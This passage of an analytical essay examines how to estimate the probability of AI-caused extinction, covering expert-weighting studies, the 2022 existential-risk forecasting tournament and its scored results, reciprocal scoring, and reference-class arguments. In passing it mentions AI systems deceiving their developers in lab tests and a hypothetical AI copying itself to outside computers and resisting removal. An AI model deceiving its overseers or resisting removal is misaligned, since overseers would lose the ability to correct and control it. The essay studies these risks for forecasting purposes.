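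Other researchers got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng removed one question at a time, as Clemen had, and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues (2014) then tried every possible way of splitting the test questions in 62 studies. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights did better in 45 of the 62. The weighted panel's middle estimate was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same few hundred or thousand answers in different combinations, so they provide less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

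Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to the 33 newer studies. They focused on splits that used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to check them. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights. On the questions set aside, they scored only 1.4 times as high, and that ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies.

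The performance-weighted panels had the better combined score because their ranges were narrower. On the questions set aside, they had about twice the information score of the equally weighted panels, but only about 75% of their calibration score. Colson and Cooke point out that this calibration gap is tiny for a score that often differs between experts by a factor of thousands. The 20% of questions set aside is also often just two questions, too few to measure calibration well. In Cooke's earlier comparisons, performance weights had the better calibration score 13 times and the worse one seven times. The evidence for the classical model therefore mostly shows that it produces more precise answers without making them much less reliable. It is not good evidence that picking the best-calibrated experts makes a panel better calibrated than averaging everyone.

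Weighting seems to help most when the best expert on the panel is statistically accurate. In studies where this was the case, the average ratio on the questions set aside was 1.54, compared with 1.14 in the others.

All of these checks measure whether performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. The same researchers wrote both sets, in the same field, and chose questions that they could answer soon. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, accepts that researchers have to rely on such checks because they mostly can't observe the target quantities in time. This may be reasonable for a panel on how a chemical spreads through soil, since the targets may be similar enough to the test questions. But if a panel's targets lie a century away, they differ from the test questions much more than the two sets of questions in any of these checks differ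 from each other.

### A panel on ice sheets

One of the 33 panels assessed ice sheets. Researchers want such estimates because melting in Greenland and Antarctica could raise sea levels for centuries, and climate models disagree about how fast. Ten experts answered 11 test questions. Colson and Cooke report the panel's scores under equal weights and two kinds of performance weights. Global weights give each expert one weight for all questions, while item weights can change from question to question, depending on how narrow the expert's range is.

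| | Equal weights | Global weights | Item weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Information score | 0.52 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Combined score | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Global weights tripled the information score, which corresponds to ranges roughly a third as wide. All three scores under global weights are identical to those of the panel's best expert, so that expert almost certainly received all the weight and the other nine received none. If the researchers used those weights for the target questions, the panel's estimates about the distant future would come from one person, chosen on the basis of 11 questions.

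The panel's global performance weights also did badly on test questions that weren't used to set them. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the global weights scored only 0.88 times as high as equal weights. They also scored lower at every other split, except when only 10% of the questions (about one) were used. The ice-sheet panel was one of only seven out of 33 for which equal weights scored higher at the 80% split. The difference was small, and the check didn't cover item weights, which did better on the original test questions. Still, Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice when a panel's performance weights score higher only on the questions used to set them, and this panel fits that description.

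Some ways of combining experts' answers can also create overconfidence that no expert had. Suppose one expert thinks a quantity is between 0 and 10 and another thinks it is between 90 and 100. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45 to 55, a narrow range that both experts think is wrong. Averaging their probabilities instead treats both original ranges as possible. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends of ranges produced significantly poor calibration in 18 of the 33 studies. One group of researchers had used it unwittingly when reanalysing a panel's estimates of sea-level rise this century.

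A classical-model panel on AI-caused extinction would need test questions that resolve soon, perhaps about next year's AI systems or about past accidents with other technologies. Suppose Expert A, whose ranges contained eight of ten true values, estimates a 2% chance of extinction, and Expert B, whose ranges contained four, estimates 60%. The panel's combined estimate would be 31% with equal weights and about 2.3% with performance weights. If the experts' views on extinction were swapped, the performance-weighted estimate would be almost 60%. Four more correct ranges on short-term questions would decide whether the panel regarded extinction as unlikely or as more likely than not, and no cross-validation study has tested whether performance on such questions helps predict who is right about extinction.

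## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first scored results

The XPT provides the most direct test of whether short-range accuracy is a guide to extinction estimates, because the same people answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts on a total of 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and related subjects. Some questions would resolve within a couple of years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172.

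### Superforecasters and experts

The institute recruited 80 experts. Of these, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and nine on climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The remaining 89 participants were superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

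The experts weren't a random sample of their fields, since they had to be willing to spend months debating existential risk. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risk. People who already worried about extinction were probably more likely to sign up as experts, which would raise the experts' estimates whether or not the worry was justified.

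Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and eventually exchanged arguments with the other group. They could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan published before the tournament, proposed measuring persuasiveness by how much an explanation improves its readers' Brier scores. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 20% to 30%. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.49, so the explanation scores 0.15. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.09, so the explanation scores −0.05.

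This works well for next year's events. For extinction by 2100, researchers can see whether an argument changed someone's estimate, but not whether the change made the estimate more accurate.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasters who can collect a prize only if humanity survives do best by predicting survival. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way round this. The organisers divide accurate forecasters into two teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions. If one team's median estimate of some risk is 2%, a member of the other team who predicted 3% has a squared error of 0.0001, while one who predicted 10% has a squared error of 0.0064 and earns less. The organisers can pay everyone within days, however distant the event.

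The hope is that people will still try to find the truth. Someone who thinks the other team is careful and accurate will expect its median to be about right, so her best prediction of that median is her own best guess about the world.

But forecasters can also match each other without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on a number, none of them gains by changing it, so the lazy answer is as stable as the careful one. But if everybody knows that Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie have to do it too to match her.

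This solution assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. That assumption may be fair for a question with good data, but it fits AI extinction poorly, because people who have studied the subject for years disagree by factors of ten or more.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates this with a simpler game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a person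 who finds it must also persuade others before the team's median will move.

Reciprocal scoring did well in a test on questions with checkable answers. Researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to reciprocal scoring, scoring against the real outcomes, or no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters rather than each other's, and may have assumed that this team would be close to the truth. That assumption is much less safe for questions about extinction.

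Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is too thin to recommend using them yet. In one experiment with a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while those paid a flat fee were more truthful. The experimenters had made collusion unusually easy, so forecasters in a real tournament might collude less.

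For years after 2030, the XPT used a modified form of reciprocal scoring. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who thought extinction was 30% likely could say so and still score well, provided she knew that most people would say far less. This removed the incentive to copy the majority, but the score didn't depend on whether her 30% was sensible, so the institute was mostly relying on participants to take the question seriously.

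A good reciprocal score shows that a person understands what other forecasters think. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams does not guarantee that they are right, because they may share a misconception. For example, physicists around 1940 agreed on the wrong speed of light and would have predicted each other's answers very well.

### The estimates, and four months of argument

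The table gives each group's median. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The AI figures in the experts' column come from about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
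| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe, although a person could also have good reasons for thinking several risks are high.

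Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. If each side had thought the other well informed and honest, both should have shifted at least a little. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were at less risk of embarrassing feedback. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates would be.

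If that explanation is right, someone who forecasts next year carefully can still be careless about 2100, so a good short-range record is little assurance that their long-range forecasts are sound. But nobody has scored the 2100 forecasts, so the researchers can't yet tell whether the extreme ones are overconfident. Someone who thought equally carefully about both dates would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 if they expected the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's. If "extreme" means close to 0% or 100%, the superforecasters' 0.38% is more extreme than a worried expert's 20%.

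Participants may have failed to persuade each other for practical reasons. In the comments under the institute's announcement, participants recalled that other people's notes were often hasty, that replies could take more than a week, and that comment threads were a poor place to work through such a complicated subject. One said he had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Another commenter gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Because there was so little real conversation, the lack of convergence is weak evidence that either side was closed to argument. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants to look more closely at why they disagreed.

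### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first scores from its 2022 tournament in September 2025 and summarized them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

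The superforecasters and the experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. The superforecasters had qualified as superforecasters on other questions, mostly about politics and economics, so this is some evidence that their skill carries over to new short-range subjects, though not that they are more skilled than the experts.

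Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

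The success of the no-change rule does not help with estimating extinction, because the rule always gives extinction a probability of 0%. Taking the median cancels out individual errors only when they go in different directions, and nearly everyone seems to have made the same error on AI.

Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems' abilities. They covered competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

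| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such surprise in a large tournament would mean little. Four surprises in the same direction mean more, but less than four separate mistakes would, because all four results depended on how fast AI was improving. Anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on all of them. If the results were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and the four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The olympiad result alone was less than four times as likely on the experts' forecast. The results are evidence that the experts had the better view of AI progress, but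 the strength of that evidence is much closer to a factor of four than of 65.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

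The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. Their extinction estimates are also closer to "nothing will happen", and the resolved questions show that a preference for such answers can help or hurt accuracy depending on the subject. Using the errors in one subject to correct forecasts in the other would have made those forecasts worse, as with nuclear proliferation and border changes in the 25-year study.

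### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped to use the short-range scores to judge whose long-run views were more credible. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the others, and all the correlations were close to zero and statistically insignificant.

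In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI extinction about an eighth of the probability that experts did (0.38% versus 3%), but they had no better record on the questions scored so far. This weakens a common argument for low estimates, that better forecasters are less worried, though it doesn't favour the experts' estimate either. Preferring 0.38% to 3% because of track records means relying on older tournaments, in which these experts mostly didn't compete.

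The finding supports only limited conclusions because the institute compared short-range accuracy with beliefs about long-range risk. It could not measure long-range accuracy, since nobody knows who is right about 2100. Skill could carry over completely even if accuracy and beliefs had a correlation of zero. Suppose the most reasonable estimate of AI extinction is 2%. The skilled forecasters all give estimates near 2%, while half of the others say 0.01% and half say 20%. With the right mix of numbers, accuracy has no correlation with how high people's estimates are, even though the skilled forecasters are much closer to 2%. Detecting this would require checking whether the accurate forecasters' estimates are less spread out, which a comparison of averages or medians wouldn't show.

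A strong correlation would also have been ambiguous, because forecasters could score well on so many of the resolved questions by predicting that nothing dramatic would happen. Someone who always predicts this would have had a good score and a very low extinction estimate without any insight into AI.

The data are also too noisy to rule out a moderate relationship. With 169 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to +0.15 (1.96/√166). And that is the interval for the correlation with people's scores, which is weaker than the correlation with their underlying skill, because luck affects the scores. The usual formula is

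measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

if the risk estimates themselves contain no noise. Reliability is the correlation to expect between the same people's scores on two similar sets of questions. The results of Himmelstein and colleagues put it at about 0.38 for 94 questions, and the standard adjustment for a shorter test (the Spearman–Brown formula) reduces this to about 0.20 for 38.

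Suppose skilled forecasters do give lower estimates of AI extinction, with a true correlation of −0.30. The measured correlation would be about −0.30 × √0.20, or −0.13, which would usually not be statistically significant with 169 participants. Even a true correlation of −0.34 would reach significance only about half the time. The reliability figure comes from a different tournament and could be too high or too low for the XPT. But the institute's result is clearly compatible with anything from a moderate negative to a moderate positive correlation between skill and worry.

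Participants' reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, had earlier seemed to support low estimates. In both groups, those with the best scores tended to see less risk. Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

| | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% (16 people) |
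| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% (5 people) |

High reciprocal scores would be a reason to trust the lower figures if people who predict others well also predict the world well. Hadshar says there is evidence of such a link at short range, but not enough to establish one at long range. She also notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may simply know each other's opinions. The institute has since scored some real outcomes, and accuracy on those doesn't favor low estimates, so the reciprocal scores look like weaker evidence than they did in 2022. But the accuracy scores are noisy, so the reciprocal scores could still turn out to be informative.

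A simpler explanation for the near-zero correlations may be that participants who disagreed about AI risk made similar short-range forecasts and so got similar scores. The researchers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If the two groups mostly expected the same things to happen by 2025, the outcomes could do little to show which group was right about 2100.

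In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues proposed a measure of how useful a short-range question is for this purpose. Forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe if some earlier event happens, and again if it doesn't. The measure is the difference between the two average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within each case. If the averages are 2% and 1.5%, with a spread of 3 points, the ratio is about 0.17, and forecasters will learn almost nothing from finding out whether the event happens. If the averages are 8% and 1%, with a spread of 2 points, the ratio is 3.5, and they should learn a lot. The price of hydrogen in 2024 would presumably have a ratio close to zero for AI extinction. An average score over 38 questions therefore includes many that didn't test either side's view of AI.

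### Faster AI progress and the risk of extinction

The AI benchmark questions are more relevant, and both groups underestimated progress on them. These errors are evidence that both groups also underestimated the chance of extinction, and that the superforecasters did so by more, only if their extinction estimates were low because they expected AI to improve slowly.

The superforecasters' own figures offer some support for this. Their medians imply an average risk of about 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.007% a year between 2050 and 2100, so they apparently thought most of the danger lay in the second half of the century. The AI experts' medians imply about 0.054% a year in the earlier period and 0.038% in the later one. If dangerous systems arrive decades sooner than the superforecasters expected, by their own reasoning they should move some of the later risk forward and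 raise the total for the century.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute also asked participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI roughly as AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier estimates.

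| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

To see what faster progress would imply, assume that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' estimates then fit a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, since 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. Suppose the benchmark results persuade them to raise that chance to 60%. Their estimate of extinction by 2100 goes up to 0.6%. If they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would go up to 1%, which is still only half of what the experts said without assuming AGI at all. (Combining medians in this way is rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

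Errors about the speed of AI progress therefore explain only part of the gap between the groups. The rest comes from disagreement about what would happen once AGI exists. Superforecasters and experts who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that an AI system might have no reason to try. A forecaster can hold all of these views and still expect rapid progress. An olympiad medal is evidence of how capable AI systems are, but it has little bearing on whether they would want to kill everyone.

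Even the increase in the table may be smaller than it looks. In the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction caused by AI, whereas the survey question specified only "human extinction". The groups' answers to the survey question, 1% and 6%, match their medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament. If participants took the new question literally, then assuming AGI by 2070 may have made hardly any difference to their estimates. The survey covered fewer people than the tournament, so the match could be a coincidence.

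To conclude that the superforecasters' estimate is far too low, one would have to assume that people who misjudged AI progress also misjudge what highly capable AI would do. This is plausible, because distrust of dramatic predictions could lead someone to doubt both fast progress and extinction, and the superforecasters' lower expectations on several subjects are consistent with such distrust. But the same distrust served them fairly well on climate technology, and the resolved questions can't show whether extinction is more like that case or like AI progress.

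### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Some are about the economic effects of AI, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of US output comes from software and information services. Others are about the climate, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that the superforecasters had the wrong picture of AI progress. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, which would barely count against the experts.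 Either way, the answer will depend on Bostrom's opinion, and people define AGI in different ways.

The extinction questions for 2030 will be almost useless for comparing the groups, because the superforecasters' probability of survival is only about 1.0002 times the experts'.

The 2030 results should be more useful for testing whether forecasting skill lasts. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024 with their accuracy in 2030 and, eventually, 2050. The LessWrong dialogue lacked this kind of evidence. If the people who did well over two years also did well over eight, their views about 2050 would deserve somewhat more weight, though 2100 would still be much further away than anything in the record. If accuracy over two years were unrelated to accuracy over eight, even on ordinary questions about technology and the economy, there would be very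 little reason to use short-range scores to choose between extinction estimates.

The institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. Their forecasts could show whether people who underestimated AI in 2022 learn from that mistake or repeat it. This would test the objection about missing feedback more directly than the XPT can, since the panel's members will be able to see some of their errors before they forecast again.

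## Whether AI-caused extinction belongs to a class of events with a track record

The XPT's first scores couldn't show whose extinction estimate deserves more trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in 2024 that no forecasting record could show this. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* claims that nobody can justify any particular estimate well enough for governments to act on it, because extinction by AI is so unlike anything people have data on. If they are right, data on overconfidence may seem useless here too.

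### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a sceptic. She can count similar cases, called a reference class, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. She can calculate the probability from a model that both sides trust. If she can do neither, she can only point to her track record and ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

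Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder. No country had left the euro before 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit would also be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much closer to unique. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

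A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Cosmos Institute contrasts AI with covid, where researchers fed hospital data into models of the epidemic and could then compare the models' predictions with actual deaths. Laboratory tests can show that an AI system deceives its developers, but no tested model turns that result into a probability of extinction.

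Even plentiful data can give unreliable estimates when extrapolated this far. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers a data set of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a neat statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the trend could make the probability 1,000 times lower.

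*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI differs from asteroids. Routine observations of the sky bear directly on the chance of an impact, so people who start with different views end up with similar numbers. But a theory in which AI kills everyone and one in which institutions keep it safe might both fit everything people have seen so far, in which case the observations don't change the odds between them. A commenter objected that aliens whose planet had never been struck by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do. The author agreed, because the aliens would know the physics, but replied that people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself.

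The meteor example shows that an event can be unprecedented and still predictable. But the rival theories about AI may not fit the evidence equally well. If one theory gave a 60% chance that AI systems would deceive their testers by now and the other gave 30%, seeing it happen would double the odds in favour of the first. The post assumes that such evidence is weak, or that the two sides would read it in opposite ways. That may be true, but it depends on what the theories predict and doesn't follow from extinction being unprecedented.

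Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with a very accurate track record of predicting elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They say the announcement would not change their minds about aliens, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

### How little a score reveals about rare events

They also argue that a good record is almost no evidence of how well someone handles very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. Her Brier score will be worse, on average, by (q − p)² than if she had said p. If she says 1% when the true chance is 0.01%, the difference is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. The table compares this with the difference from a modest mistake about a coin toss.

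| True chance | Forecast | Average extra Brier score | Average extra log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster could exaggerate the risk of each of 100 rare events a hundredfold and lose about as much in total as she would by once saying 60% instead of 50%. Such exaggeration could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary questions in a tournament.

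Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect a habit of overestimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They estimate that a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G would require about a hundred million forecasts from each under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that the habit is "simply empirically undetectable".

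Those huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, so that luck in the questions outweighs the difference between them. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores except where the true chance is below 1%, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern such rare events, and the rest could be dropped. Bigger errors would show up sooner. If someone gave 1% to 300 independent events and none happened, that would already look suspicious, because a calibrated forecaster would see this only about 5% of the time.

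So the error is detectable in principle, and tournaments such as IARPA's miss it mainly because they include so few questions about rare events. Organisers could write several hundred questions about dam failures or coups in stable countries and learn a good deal about who estimates small probabilities well. That would solve the problem of rarity, but it wouldn't show that the same people are good at judging events with no precedent.

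The last row of the table is a problem for low estimates. The Brier score penalizes a hundredfold underestimate no more than a hundredfold overestimate. The log score penalizes the underestimate about four times as much, but forecasters incur that penalty only when the event happens. Until then, a forecaster who says 0.01% scores better than those who give higher estimates, as people with low estimates of nuclear war have so far.

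Narayanan and Kapoor think the log score's harshness towards underestimates may inflate published estimates, since an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of her range. This doesn't convincingly explain inflation. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. She should report the average, 0.505%, which also gets the best expected score. That is about half the high figure but 50 times the low one, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the risk is 1%.

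### Replies to the argument

A reader commenting under the essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about the chance of an unprecedented event, and no reference class or tested model supports it either. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

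The essay partly anticipates this. It argues that the burden of evidence falls on those who cite high estimates, because they want governments to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a law, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk is low. The essay also argues that if anyone's numbers deserve weight, it is the forecasting experts' rather than the AI experts'. That view relied on earlier research in which subject experts did worse, but the XPT's first scores, which came out a year after the essay, showed no clear difference between the groups.

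Defenders of probabilities for unique events add that nobody can avoid judging how likely such events are. A government that ignores a risk is acting as if it were small, and if it calls the risk "negligible", one reader will take that to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves relied on a number when they responded to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

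Giving a numerical estimate can also commit a person to changing it in response to evidence, whereas saying only that one is "worried" or "not worried" does not. Suppose one person gives extinction 0.1% and another gives it 10%, and they agree to watch whether an AI system copies itself to outside computers and resists removal within five years. The first thinks this has a 2% chance of happening and would raise her extinction estimate to 2% if it did. The second gives it a 70% chance and would go up to 12%. If the five years pass without it, the second person must drop to about 5% to be consistent, since 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 5.3% is about 10%.

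This is a good argument for stating probabilities but a weaker one for relying on them. The five years would test the 2% and the 70%, but not whether a self-copying AI system justifies an estimate of 12%. Cosmos Institute also argues that governments don't need a headline figure, because they already prepare for pandemics without one by funding several approaches at once and starting with cheap, reversible measures. Officials still have to judge which dangers deserve such measures, though a rough judgment may be enough.

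### How much the choice of class matters

Some people have tried to find reference classes anyway. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected sets of past cases that superhuman AI might belong to and calculated the rate of extinction, or something comparable, in each. Freitas-Groff meant the results as priors, which are starting estimates to be adjusted in light of other arguments. For human extinction caused by AI by 2070, they ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives the figures for a 50-year period.

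| Class of cases | Weighted average | Highest figure in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Species that encountered a much more capable one | 6.7% | 67% |

The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Combining the classes doesn't give a single estimate, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean across classes is about 3.8%, and the geometric mean is about 0.03%.

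Within each class, a forecaster must still choose which cases to count. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only species that counts as newly intelligent, the extinction rate is 50%. Other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no species that they drove to extinction. The same fossil evidence gives a rate of about 6% if the damage is spread over all eight great ape species, and 0.1% if it is spread over 450 primate species.

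Inventions raise a similar problem. Humanity has survived all of them, so the raw rate of extinction is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids a zero estimate with a standard method that adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, so the estimate after n inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Counting seven broad categories of dangerous invention gives 0.5/8, or about 6%, while splitting the same history into 80 separate inventions gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. Another standard method, which adds one extinction and one survival, nearly doubles both estimates.

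Critics call this reference-class tennis, because each side can keep answering with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a given number. High estimates, for instance, depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. This seems right, and it can be quantified. To get from the 6.7% in the last row to 99%, a person needs evidence about 1,400 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Getting from 6.7% down to 0.01% takes evidence about 700 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. But a person who starts from the known threats, at 0.005%, only has to double the odds to reach 0.01%. The exercise can't establish which starting point is right, and Freitas-Groff describes it as rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final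 word.

Ordinary events have this problem too. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. For example, a 60-year-old woman might both smoke and run marathons, and smokers her age are more likely to die within ten years than marathon runners her age. Hájek thinks we can solve part of the problem by accepting that every probability is relative to some condition. Her chance of death given that she smokes and her chance given that she runs are different quantities, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one she should use when buying life insurance.

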